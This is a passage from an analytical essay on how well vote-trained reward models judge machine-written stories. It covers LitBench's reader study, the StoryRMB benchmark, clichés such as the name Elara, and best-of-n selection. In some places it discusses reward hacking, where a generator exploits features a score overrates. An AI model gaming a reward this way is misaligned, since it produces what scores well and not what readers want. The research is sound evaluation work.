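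Better training cannot fix this if the scorer's only input is the story. Such a scorer gives the same text the same score whatever the other stories contain, so it must add the same constant c for the twist in both situations. The correct value of c is +0.47 in one and −0.40 in the other. The best compromise is halfway between them, at 0.035, which is wrong by 0.435 in both. This holds whatever the size of the model, the quality of the labels or the form of the function.

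A generative reward model reads two stories together, but this helps very little. If both have the twist, it gives no reason to prefer either one. If only one has it, the comparison doesn't show how common the twist is in the thousands of other stories.

A fixed score can still be right as long as generators use the twist at the same rate. If the people who supply the preferences have already read many stories with the twist, a reward model can learn to subtract 0.4 for it, and that penalty will hold until generators drop the twist or readers forget it. The right penalty also depends on who will read the stories and what else they have read. Someone who asks a language model for one bedtime story a year may never see a second lighthouse, while a magazine editor may see several in a morning.

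Mozo Quesada and colleagues measure names in a way that makes the same point. Their Slop Ratio is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a collection of stories share a name:

Slop Ratio = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of named characters and cᵢ is the number with name i. If 22 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 78 have different names, the ratio is (22 × 21) / (100 × 99), or 4.7%. The models in the study averaged 7.3%. The formula would divide by zero for a story with only one named character, so the researchers set the ratio to 0 in that case. Roongta and colleagues similarly collected up to ten answers to each writing task and compared their opening words, because a single answer can't show whether a model always begins the same way.

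A fixed ban on known clichés has the same weakness as a fixed score. Mozo Quesada and colleagues listed each model's 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The Slop Ratio fell to about 1.6%, but almost all of the remaining repetition came from other names that the models had begun to overuse. One version of Google's Gemma used the name Hemlock 44 times. The ban also made the names less natural. In the English stories, the share of characters with names in a register of real American names fell from 52% to 20%.

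Three people in the same study compared pairs of stories without knowing how the names had been chosen. One story in each pair was the model's ordinary output, and the other came from a method that had cut repetition across the collection by 95%. The readers judged the less repetitive method's names more natural in six of the eight pairs where they reached a majority, with four ties. This difference is well within chance. But they judged the ordinary output more creative in seven of ten decided pairs. As the argument predicts, readers who saw only two stories at a time showed no clear dislike of names that were badly overused in the collection. However, the sample is tiny, and one of the three was the study's first author.

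### What the votes may have taught anyway

The voters on r/WritingPrompts had seen stock plots before, and many of the low-voted stories presumably contained some, so the reward model may have learned to score such plots lower. Among the features that Fein and colleagues extracted from the votes, an abrupt shift from despair to hope counted against a story, and a machine story with the same shift might lose points too. This gives some protection against clichés that machines share with human writers. It gives little against the name Elara, because almost all of LitBench's training stories date from 2014 to 2022, and the forum's readers could hardly have tired of the name before language models made it common.

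Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research finding that people who compare texts tend to prefer familiar content. If forum voters do the same, a reward model trained on their choices may favour typical plots and phrases over unusual ones.

Hamilton and Mimno's work gives another reason not to rely too much on rarity. They looked for their 11 words in the stories used to turn OLMo into an assistant and found them in only 3,053 of 78,958, or about 4%, yet the words were far more common in the stories OLMo then wrote. A small amount of training data can apparently have a large effect, so a few low-voted lighthouse stories might influence a reward model more than the simplified calculation suggests. But where the training data paired a preferred text with a rejected one, they counted only the preferred one, so their figures can't show whether the words were more common in the texts that people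 or other models preferred. Their explanation, that training steers models towards inoffensive stories, is speculation.

The language model underneath the reward model may also detect machine prose, since its training text included much of the web. But by the formula above, a feature for "sounds like a machine" gets a negative weight, and so lowers the score, only if it is stronger in the losing stories than in the winning ones. This could happen if the feature also responds to bland human writing that got few votes. Only experiments can show how strong the effect is.

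### The missing experiment

The obvious way to test the LitBench reward model is to add a known cliché to a story, or remove one, and measure how much the score changes. Neither Fein and colleagues nor *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports such a test.

The nearest evidence comes from LAMP, a set of paragraphs written by language models and edited by professional writers to improve them. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) lists clichés among the faults of such writing, along with purple prose, poor sentence structure and needless explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues built a test from expert judgements of LAMP paragraphs, which includes comparisons between machine versions and human-edited ones. Fein and colleagues ran their reward model on this test, and it agreed with the experts on 578 of 1,210 pairs, or 47.8%,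 which is no better than guessing.

A missing penalty for machine clichés could explain the result, but so could other factors. The edits fixed many faults at once, the texts were paragraphs and not whole stories, and the judges were experts instead of forum voters. Reward models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on LAMP reached 74% on a wider benchmark that includes this test, so models can learn at least some of these preferences from pairs that contain machine faults.

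Names would be the easiest clichés to test. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with placeholders for the characters and fill in the names later. A researcher could fill the same placeholder with Elara in one copy and Sarah in another, then score both. Any difference in score would come from the name. Swapping two ordinary names, such as Sarah and Laura, would show how much the score moves for any change of name. Testing settings would take more rewriting, and the control would replace one ordinary setting with another. To test endings, the researcher could delete a closing paragraph that explains the moral from one copy and, as a control, a different paragraph of the same length from another.

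If the Elara copies scored about the same as the Sarah copies, the reward model would have no penalty for the name. If they scored 0.4 lower on average, the model would have learned a penalty, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give the Elara copy about a 40% chance of winning. The researcher should test many clichés, because the missing-penalty argument allows some to raise the score and others to lower it.

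Testing the effect of repetition would require two groups of readers. One group would read 20 stories, including one with a heroine called Elara, and the other would read 20 stories, including 12 with a heroine called Elara. Both groups would then choose between two copies of a new story that differ only in whether the heroine is called Elara or Sarah. If the second group chose the Elara copy less often, the reward model's single prediction could match at most one of the groups.

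### How POLARIS found its cliché criterion

Rajendhran and colleagues penalised clichés more directly. For POLARIS, they wrote a scoring rubric that a language-model judge applies to each story during training. To find out what the rubric should penalise, they compared stories by language models with human stories, a comparison that the voted pairs lack.

Three of the ten negative criteria in the rubric came from this comparison. "Generic and templated language" covers stock phrases and boilerplate. "Predictability and cliché" covers formulaic plots and recycled storylines, which Rajendhran and colleagues found more typical of machine stories than of human ones. "Overwrought language" covers the purple prose of optimised models. The judge scores each criterion separately and cites evidence from the text. The ten negative criteria can take away up to 151 points, while the six positive ones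 can add at most 100.

This adds a penalty that votes on human stories could not teach, but it doesn't solve the problem of repetition across stories. The judge scores one story at a time, so it can mark down a plot only if it already treats that plot as formulaic. A lighthouse keeper called Elias may be unobjectionable in one story, and the judge has no record of how many others he appears in.

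## How accurate the scores are when both stories are by language models

Researchers can guess from the training data where a vote-trained reward model will misjudge stories by language models, but not how often. To measure that, they have to show people pairs of these stories and count how often people prefer the one with the higher score. Fein and colleagues did this with the LitBench model, which scores the more popular story higher in 78% of pairs of human-written stories.

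### The LitBench reader study

Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, 2,560 in all. They scored every story with their Bradley–Terry model and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. They recruited 46 crowd-workers through the website Prolific, paid them $12 an hour and tested whether they understood the task. Between 10 and 13 workers read each pair and chose the better story, for a total of 400 to 520 choices.

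In the 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues report that the workers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. The 2026 conference version gives 56.4% and 43.6%. The preprint's figures total only 98%, perhaps because some workers had no preference. Leaving those workers out would raise the 57% to 58.2%, so dropping them can't explain why the later figure is lower. The difference between 57% and 56.4% is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

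The preprint also compares the reward model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language-model judge on the forum stories. Claude agreed with the workers on these pairs no more often than chance. The comparison was not quite even, because the reward model's scores determined the pairs. It had rated the two stories in each pair very differently, while Claude may have rated them about the same. In an even comparison, Claude would also pick the best and worst of the 64 stories, and readers would judge those pairs too.

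### How far the result is from chance

A 95% interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For a share p of n independent answers, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.564 and 460 answers, the middle of the possible range, this gives 51.9% to 60.9%, which excludes 50%.

However, the answers are not independent, because 10 to 13 of them concern the same two stories. If one of the stories is plainly better, nearly everyone will choose it, and the twelfth answer adds little to the first eleven. The uncertainty therefore depends on how much the pairs differ from each other. Let s be the standard deviation, from pair to pair, of the share of readers who prefer the higher-scoring story. The squared standard error is then

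s² / 40 + (p(1 − p) − s²) / 460

and the interval widens as s grows.

| Spread between pairs (s) | 95% interval for the 56.4% |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 51.9% to 60.9% |
| 10 points | 51.0% to 61.8% |
| 15 points | 50.1% to 62.7% |
| 20 points | 48.9% to 63.9% |

A spread of 15 points is not extreme. It would mean that in about a third of the pairs, fewer than 41% or more than 71% of readers chose the higher-scoring story. The model probably did better than guessing, but a somewhat larger spread would make that unclear.

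Adding more readers per pair would help little, because the first term of the formula depends only on the number of prompts. With a spread of 15 points and 12 readers per pair, it would take about 175 prompts to narrow the interval to plus or minus three points. Forty prompts also cover few kinds of story, and both generators came from the same company.

### Why 56% and 78% measure different things

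The 78% and 56.4% figures aren't directly comparable because they count different things. The 78% is measured on forum pairs, each with one right answer that combines the votes of many readers, while the 56.4% counts agreement with individual readers. If readers split 60 to 40 on a pair, a model that prefers the majority's choice is fully right by the forum measure, but only 60% of the readers agree with it.

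Reader disagreement therefore puts a ceiling on the result. Suppose that on every pair a share c of readers prefers the more popular story, and that the reward model gives that story the higher score in a share a of the pairs. The share of readers who agree with the model is

a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

Setting this to 56.4% shows what a must be for different values of c.

| Readers who prefer the more popular story (c) | Pairs the model orders as most readers do (a) |
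|---|---|
| 56.4% | 100% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 61.4% | 78% |
| 65% | 71% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 61% |

If a typical pair of machine-written stories split readers about 61 to 39, the reward model did as well on these stories as on human ones. If the split was 70 to 30, it ordered only two-thirds of the pairs correctly. We can't tell from the overall figure which split is closer to the truth.

In the preprint, Fein and colleagues treat the roughly 40% disagreement as room for better training signals. Part of it may instead be disagreement among the readers, which no scorer can remove. Some evidence suggests that readers can agree about machine prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers compare drafts and edited versions produced by language models. When the researchers' reward model scored two versions more than three points apart on its ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred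 the higher-scoring one about 80% of the time. Crowd-workers choosing between two competent stories by GPT-4.1 may agree much less often. Fein and colleagues' data could help show how often they agree if each pair's readers were split into two groups and the groups' majorities compared.

The reader study could also be harder than the forum test, even for a good scorer, because its pairs were chosen differently. LitBench's forum test leaves out pairs where readers' votes were nearly tied. The reader study leaves out pairs where the model's scores were close, but readers may still have seen little difference between the stories in the remaining pairs.

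The study is easy in another way, because it compares the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories for each prompt. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, those two stories lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, while two stories drawn at random lie about 1.1 apart. The Bradley–Terry formula makes the logarithm of the odds of a preference proportional to the score gap. In the study, 56.4% of readers preferred the higher-scoring story, which gives a logarithm of 0.257. For two random stories it would be about 0.062, which corresponds to only 51.5% of readers preferring the higher-scoring one.

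The 51.5% is a rough extrapolation. If the top-scoring stories sometimes contain something the model overrates, preference would rise less with score at the extremes, and accuracy on pairs from the middle of the range would be higher than 51.5%. But the estimate shows how much accuracy depends on which stories are compared. Choosing between the best and worst of 64 stories is much easier than choosing between two arbitrary ones, and developers who keep the top story usually care how it compares with an average one.

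Fein and colleagues conclude in the conference version that their models generalise to new stories by language models, and that developers can use them to improve writing systems. The study supports a weaker claim, that extreme scores contain some information about what crowd-workers like. The abstract has also become more cautious. In the preprint, the models "consistently align with human preferences" on the new stories, while in the conference version their rankings align "more closely" with those preferences.

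### The five sets of the Writing Quality Benchmark

In an appendix to the conference version, Fein and colleagues also ran the reward model on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled from five sets of paired texts. One of the five is LAMP, the collection of edited paragraphs described earlier.

| Set | Who wrote the two texts | Who decided which is better |
|---|---|---|
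| Synthetic Mirror | An award-winning author, in *The New Yorker*, and GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing in the author's style from a summary | No reader; the author's paragraph counts as better |
| Style Mimic | An award-winning author and a student on a creative-writing degree who imitated the author | No reader; the author's paragraph counts as better |
| LAMP test set | Two of three versions of a paragraph: a language model's draft, the draft after a model's edits, and the draft after a professional writer's edits | Three professional writers, by majority |
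| Art or Artifice | Two of four stories for one prompt: the *New Yorker* original and versions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Three experts, by majority |
| LM Arena | Two chatbots, answering a request for creative writing | Users of a public website that compares chatbots |

Only LM Arena consists entirely of pairs in which language models wrote both texts. By simple counting, this is also true of one in three LAMP pairs and half of the pairs in Art or Artifice. (Chakrabarty and colleagues give two-thirds and three-quarters, which are the shares of machine-written texts rather than of pairs.)

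The texts also differ in length. Synthetic Mirror, Style Mimic and LAMP use passages of 200 to 400 words, while the Art or Artifice stories run to 1,500 words or more. Chakrabarty and colleagues drew the LM Arena pairs from 100,000 creative-writing comparisons. They kept comparisons without a tie whose answers were in English and 100 to 2,000 words long, which left 7,981. They then had GPT-4o remove requests that were not really creative writing, which left 1,959 pairs. These pairs answer many kinds of request, not only requests for stories.

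The table below shows the LitBench model's results, with intervals calculated from the formula given earlier. Every set except LM Arena lists each pair twice, once in each order. A Bradley–Terry model gives the same answer in either order, so the repeats add no evidence, and the last column halves the number of pairs for those four sets.

| Set | Correct pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval | Interval with each pair counted once |
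|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 563 of 1,122 | 50.18% | 47.3% to 53.1% | 46.0% to 54.3% |
| Style Mimic | 201 of 301 | 66.78% | 61.5% to 72.1% | 59.2% to 74.3% |
| LAMP test set | 578 of 1,210 | 47.77% | 45.0% to 50.6% | 43.8% to 51.7% |
| Art or Artifice | 68 of 144 | 47.22% | 39.1% to 55.4% | 35.7% to 58.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,053 of 1,959 | 53.75% | 51.5% to 56.0% | 51.5% to 56.0% |

The intervals for Style Mimic and LM Arena exclude 50%, and the other three include it. Accuracy is slightly below 50% on LAMP and Art or Artifice, but neither result shows that the model did worse than guessing. Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow for these two sets, because several pairs share texts. The 72 different pairs in Art or Artifice come from 12 prompts.

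The model was most accurate on Style Mimic, the only set in which people wrote both texts. On LM Arena it scored 53.75%, less than four points better than guessing, as one would expect if it were less accurate on machine-written text. LM Arena is also the set most like the reader study, since machines wrote both texts and ordinary readers judged them, and the model's score there is not far below the reader study's 56.4%.

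LM Arena is hard for other systems too. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested 17 systems on it, which scored between 44.3% and 59.6%. They suggest that the users' judgements are noisier than those of experts. *EnGRICH*, by Li and colleagues, tests newer systems on the same 1,959 pairs. Six public reward models scored between 52.8% and 59.2%. Gemma 3, a general model with 12 billion parameters, scored 59.6% before any training on the team's preference data and 65.2% after it. Since a model can reach about 65% on these pairs, noisy judgements can't fully explain the LitBench model's 53.75%. LitBench's votes were only part of the data used to train Gemma 3 here, so its gain can't be credited to them.

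### Separating the texts from the judges

None of these results shows how much accuracy falls because a language model wrote the stories, since the judges changed too. In LAMP and Art or Artifice, professional writers and other experts replaced forum voters. In LM Arena, people rated answers, often to their own requests. Synthetic Mirror has no judges and assumes that a celebrated author writes better than a language model.

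On Style Mimic, which contains no machine text, the LitBench model's accuracy was 67%, about 11 points lower than on the forum. Some of the drop may come from the change from whole stories to short passages, and some from how the set defines the better text. Its labels count a student's imitation as worse than the original even if the imitation is better. On the other sets, similar changes could explain part of any drop in accuracy, so the drop can't be attributed to machine authorship alone.

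StoryER's rank correlation with readers' ratings fell from 0.58 on forum stories to 0.34 on machine stories. This comparison avoids the problem above because recruited readers rated both groups. With 200 stories in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Chen and colleagues also tested another 200 human stories, all horror, and again found a correlation of 0.58.

They also tested coherence on another set of 200 machine stories, where the correlation was only 0.19. They attribute this to the lack of incoherent stories in the training data. They then retrained the model with extra pairs in which a forum story with few votes had to score higher than a deliberately faulty story made with earlier researchers' methods.

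| StoryER version | Accuracy on human pairs | Correlation, human forum stories | Correlation, machine stories | Correlation, machine coherence set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 73.9% | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Votes and faulty stories | 70.4% | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The faulty stories taught the reward model to detect incoherence, but its agreement with readers on the other machine stories became slightly worse. Those stories were mostly coherent, so the better ones differed from the rest in ways the faulty examples didn't cover. Current language models rarely write incoherent short stories, so the 0.34 is more relevant today than the 0.19.

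### Newer generators

The best results on stories by more recent models come from StoryRMB, the benchmark of four-story sets that Xia and colleagues built for *StoryAlign*. A system is right about a set only if it gives the preferred story the highest score, so guessing has an accuracy of 25%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Grok model and Qwen-Long wrote most of the stories, and about 250 sets include a story by a person. The two reward models that Xia and colleagues trained had accuracies of 75.0% and 61.4%. GPT-4o, the best existing system, was right 66.3% of the time. The reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on expert edits was right 24.0% of the time, about the same as guessing.

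These models learned only partly from readers' votes. Of roughly 100,000 training pairs, about 6,000 compared two human stories by how many readers each had. Another 30,000 paired a human story with a language model's deliberately worse rewrite. In about 10,000 pairs, language models continued the same story with and without access to the original continuation, and the researchers counted the version written with access as better. In the remaining 54,000 or so, a language model chose between two machine stories. The training therefore included much machine fiction, which the LitBench training pairs lack almost entirely. The 75.0% shows that a reward model can learn to rank machine stories after training on many of them, but not whether training on votes for human stories would carry over to machine stories.

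The benchmark's labels come partly from language models. Four models scored the candidates on creativity, coherence, fluency, characterisation and relevance, and people then checked the resulting rankings. When the models' rankings disagreed strongly, with an average Kendall correlation below 0.6, people ranked the stories themselves. Human checkers may lean towards the ranking they are shown. A reward model that had learned language models' preferences from those 54,000 pairs could therefore do well on this benchmark without agreeing as closely with independent readers. The four stories in a set usually come from four different generators, so a system could also do better by recognising the strongest generator's style.

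Higher accuracy on human stories can't replace a test on machine stories. The reward model in *UniCreative*, built on an 8-billion-parameter model and trained on LitBench's votes and a smaller set of greetings, reaches 80.7% on the LitBench test pairs, slightly above the original 78%. But those pairs are still human stories from the forum, so the improvement could come from modelling the forum's taste better, without any change in accuracy on machine stories.

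Developers are already using the LitBench model on newer generators. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* used it to score stories by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, during training. The researchers evaluated the trained generator on a separate writing benchmark, which doesn't measure how often readers would prefer the higher-scoring of two Qwen stories. They could measure this by repeating the reader study with the new model's stories, including some random pairs as well as pairs of the best and worst.

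## Whether the scores favour machine prose over human prose

A reward model could rank machine-written stories well against each other and still score machine prose higher than human prose overall. Detecting this requires comparing stories by people with stories by language models. The fault would do the most harm when a developer scores both kinds of story together or uses the scores to train a generator.

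Suppose a developer has 500 human stories and 500 machine stories that readers like equally, and keeps the 200 highest-scoring ones as training data. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the machine stories average one point higher. The developer keeps about 163 machine stories and 37 human ones, so a generator trained on them is trained mostly on machine prose.

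Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect with no human stories involved. If the score rises with habits typical of machine prose, such as endings that explain the moral, rollouts (stories written during training) with open endings will tend to score lower, and the generator will write fewer of them. Mixed comparisons can indicate this risk but can't confirm it, because they measure the gap between two large groups of stories, while training depends on small differences among one model's rollouts.

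Xia and colleagues argue that existing reward models favour machine stories, and that this is a key reason why language models still write so unlike people. Their evidence comes from StoryRMB, their benchmark of four-story sets.

### How StoryRMB labels its stories

Each of the 1,133 sets has a prompt, one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. In 624 sets, language models wrote all four stories, and four language models scored them. Annotators ranked the stories themselves in the 230 sets where the scoring models disagreed strongly. In the other 394, annotators only checked the models' ranking, which stood if they couldn't decide.

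The other 509 sets each contain one human story. Xia and colleagues took 600 prompts, each with a forum user's story, from WritingPrompts, a public collection of r/WritingPrompts posts. Three language models wrote rival stories. Their instructions were to write like a thoughtful novelist and not an AI, so the rivals may differ from the models' usual prose. The researchers removed human stories of under 100 words and assumed that the remaining one was the best in its set. The annotators, who were English graduates, only had to confirm this. They marked 91 sets "unsure", and the researchers dropped them. (The introduction to *StoryAlign* mentions human stories for only about 250 prompts, but 509 is the count that fits, because 509 and 624 add up to 1,133.)

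### Results on StoryRMB

The table gives the accuracy of the 13 existing systems that Xia and colleagues tested, over both kinds of set.

| System | Training as a judge of text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none, prompted | 66.3% |
| Grok 3 | none, prompted | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none, prompted | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | none, prompted | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM | general preferences | 49.7% |
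| Skywork-Reward (27 billion) | general preferences | 32.7% |
| GRM | general preferences | 31.1% |
| Skywork-Reward (8 billion) | general preferences | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | none, prompted | 24.3% |
| WQRM | professional writers' edits | 24.0% |
| InternLM2-Reward (20 billion) | general preferences | 21.3% |
| InternLM2-Reward (7 billion) | general preferences | 18.7% |
| QRM | general preferences | 14.9% |

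Seven of the eight reward models learned from general preferences, such as which of two chatbot answers people liked better. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the eighth, WQRM, on edited paragraphs. None of the eight learned mainly from votes on stories, and they do not include the LitBench model.

Three of the systems did clearly worse than guessing, which would score within about 2.5 points of 25% on this many sets. A preference for machine prose could explain their results. A system that guessed on the model-only sets and never picked the human story would be right about 14% of the time overall, close to QRM's 14.9%. However, a preference for the weakest of the four generators could also lower a system's score below 25%.

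Xia and colleagues also compared the accuracy of seven of the existing systems on the two kinds of set, in a bar chart without printed values. They report that it was significantly lower on the sets with a human story, and take this as a sign that the systems prefer machine stories. StoryReward, the model they trained, did better than the other systems on those sets.

Lower accuracy on mixed sets does not by itself show a preference for machine prose, because a system with no preference would still pick one of the three machine stories 75% of the time. Its accuracy would have to fall below 25% to show one, and GPT-4o's cannot have been much below that. GPT-4o was right on about 751 sets in total, so even if it got all 624 model-only sets right, it must have picked the human story in about 127 of the 509 mixed sets, or 25%. If it got 80% of the model-only sets right, it picked the human story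 in about half of the mixed ones.

The same caution applies to a scoring method that Xia and colleagues took from earlier work, in which a language model rates each story. It picked the preferred story in 94% of the model-only sets and 54% of the mixed ones. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to four stories. If h is the score of the human story and each machine story scores m, the chance that the human story comes first is

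e^h / (e^h + 3e^m)

This equals 54% when h is about 1.26 points higher than m. Against a single machine story, the same gap would give the human story a 78% chance of winning. The method therefore seems to rank human stories above machine ones on average, though less consistently than the benchmark's labels.

The 94% may also be too high a baseline. In 394 of the 624 model-only sets, the label began as a ranking by language models, so another language model would probably agree with it. Some of the drop from 94% to 54% may therefore come from how the two halves of the benchmark were labelled.

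### Weaknesses of the mixed sets

The human story is the right answer in all 509 mixed sets, so every mistake counts in favour of machine prose, whether it comes from a preference or from inaccuracy. A program that could only detect machine text would be right every time. The benchmark has no set in which an excellent machine story should rank above a dull human one, so a scorer would get no credit for ranking such a pair correctly.

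The labelling made this outcome likely. The annotators had to confirm a given answer, and the question, as Xia and colleagues describe it, apparently told them which story a person had written. As English graduates, they might have recognised the machine prose anyway. The only alternative the paper mentions is "unsure", and the sets marked that way were probably those in which a machine story came closest to the human one. Dropping them left the sets that best fitted the researchers' assumption.

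Length may also have affected the results. StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000 words, while LitBench's forum stories average 550. If the human stories in StoryRMB are about as short as LitBench's, most are compared with much longer ones. Xia and colleagues note that reward models tend to favour longer texts, but they don't give separate lengths for the human and machine stories.

A fairer test would let readers choose without knowing who wrote each story, and would keep the pairs in which they chose the machine story. This would make it easy to separate bias from inaccuracy. Suppose readers prefer the human story in 50 of 100 pairs and the machine story in the other 50. A scorer that agrees with them on 30 pairs from each half is only 60% accurate, but it is unbiased. A scorer that agrees with them on 20 pairs where they chose the human story and 40 where they chose the machine story is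 also 60% accurate, but it picks the machine story 70 times instead of 50.

### Blind comparisons by readers

Readers are less sure that the human stories are better when they don't know who wrote them. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from WritingPrompts with 100 by five language models. Readers and a language-model judge rated the stories on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them. The table shows six of the average ratings, out of 5.

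| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers rated the machine stories higher on ten of the 11 qualities, and the human stories higher only on surprise. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Only those for authenticity and elaboration passed the usual test of significance, and neither passes a stricter threshold that allows for 11 comparisons, though elaboration comes close. The safest reading is that the readers rated the machine and human stories about equally.

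This is hard to reconcile with the labels in StoryRMB, whose human stories come from the same collection. If the four stories in a set were equally good, the human one would be picked as the best in about 150 of 600 sets by chance. The annotators confirmed it as the best in 509. Xia and colleagues may have picked better human stories, or their English graduates may have preferred human prose more strongly than the readers Tutone and colleagues recruited. But some of the gap probably comes from asking annotators to confirm an answer rather than choose one.

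The judge favoured the machine stories much more strongly. It rated them significantly higher on all 11 qualities and gave every one of them the maximum for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so its ratings could not rank the machine stories on those six. It also ranked the human stories poorly. The rank correlation between its ratings and the readers' was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

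Tutone and colleagues used the same model that judged the stories to compute each story's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, word by word. The more predictable a story was to the model, the higher the model tended to rate it on every quality, including novelty and surprise. Stories by language models tend to be predictable to other language models, so this tendency would raise their scores.

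Chakrabarty and colleagues print an example of a judge preferring machine prose to a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022. In Ernaux's text, the narrator remembers a restaurant in Tours where the staff treated her party with contempt. The machine version calls the meal "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The judge praised the machine version's emotional depth. The prompted judges they tested on their benchmark did especially badly when comparing a human text with a machine text.

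### Expert and lay readers

Readers with literary training judge machine prose more harshly than other readers do, at least when it comes from a prompted model with no further training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgements of pairs of short excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The judges were 28 readers trained in a master's programme in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models had only a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers favoured the machine excerpts for writing quality, choosing them in 50% to 62% of trials depending on the model, but showed no clear preference on how well the excerpts matched a given author's style.

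The general readers also barely agreed with each other on writing quality, with a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41 for the trained readers. With choices split nearly evenly, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers agree on about 54 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A majority of such readers may favour machine prose, but no scorer could predict an individual's choice with much accuracy.

Fine-tuning models on books (continuing their training on them) changed the experts' verdict. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used a similar design. When the models were only prompted, a majority of lay judges chose the human excerpt for writing quality in 44.0% of 150 pairs. With fine-tuned models, that share fell by 12.9 points, to 31.1% of 90 pairs. Among expert judges, the share fell by 44.9 points for quality and 53.1 for style. Both groups then preferred the machine's text, with no significant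 difference between the groups. The paper suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had let experts recognise machine prose.

Lay readers do not necessarily prefer good human writing to machine writing. Marco and colleagues cite Porter and Machery (2024), who found that lay readers preferred machine texts even to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare.

Forum voters probably resemble the general readers more than the trained ones. If so, a reward model trained on their votes might be predicting their taste correctly when it ranks machine prose slightly above human prose. The same ranking would be a mistake for a developer who wants to please experts. It also would not show what readers will think after their hundredth machine story, because blind comparisons and votes concern one or two stories at a time.

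### What is known about vote-trained models

One model trained only on votes, the LitBench model from Fein and colleagues, has been tested on pairs of human and machine prose. The test, Synthetic Mirror, pairs paragraphs by award-winning authors with machine imitations and always counts the author's paragraph as the better one. The model was right 50.18% of the time, so it chose the human text in about half the pairs. Art or Artifice also contains pairs of human and machine prose, but the published result doesn't separate them from the other pairs.

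On these passages, the LitBench model favoured neither machine nor human prose overall. It also didn't score celebrated authors higher, so a developer couldn't rely on it to steer a generator towards writing like theirs.

The result is much weaker evidence about whole stories written in response to forum prompts. The passages in Synthetic Mirror are short, and the human ones are literary prose, which vote-trained models may underrate, as StoryER apparently did with published fiction. If the LitBench model marked down both literary style and machine style, the two effects could cancel and produce 50%. In that case, the model might score an ordinary forum story clearly above a machine one. It might also do the opposite, because the machine paragraphs imitated particular authors, and a language model's default style might score higher than its imitations.

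The general-purpose models' results on StoryRMB can't settle this either. Those models were trained mostly on chatbot answers, many written by machines, while the LitBench model was trained on pairs of human stories. Its training therefore didn't directly reward or penalise machine authorship. Any preference it has must come from features that voters favoured and that happen to be more or less common in machine prose.

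The votes favoured introspection, which is more common in machine stories, but also self-reference, which is rarer in them. Predictability might give machine stories the advantage. The readers recruited by Tutone and colleagues gave slightly higher ratings to stories with lower perplexity, meaning more predictable prose, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. If forum voters share this slight preference, a reward model could learn to score predictable prose higher, and machine stories would gain the most.

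Their 200 stories would make a good test, because readers have already rated the human and machine stories nearly equal. A researcher could score them with the LitBench model and check whether the machine stories come out far ahead. The human stories would need screening first, since some may be among the forum posts the model was trained on. Adding stories by models fine-tuned on books would show whether the score responds to the faults experts notice in machine prose or to some other trace of machine authorship.

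## Choosing the best of many generated stories

Best-of-n selection generates n stories and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It is the mildest way to optimise against that score. Unlike training, it leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so an error in the score affects which story a reader sees but not how the generator writes later ones.

Selection can also only return a story that the generator has already written. If one kind of story turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 contains one about 1.6% of the time, so selection can't return it more often than that, even if the reward model greatly overrates it. With 1,000 candidates, the limit rises to about 63%. This also limits how much selection can improve the stories. If every draft is about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, the winner will be too. If half the drafts have a lighthouse and lighthouses don't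 affect the score, about half the winners will have one.

Selection is a mild method, but it is not necessarily safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares it with training and with rewriting prompts, and argues that no method is always the least vulnerable. Selection does a lot of damage if the generator already often writes texts that the reward model overrates.

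### The expected gain

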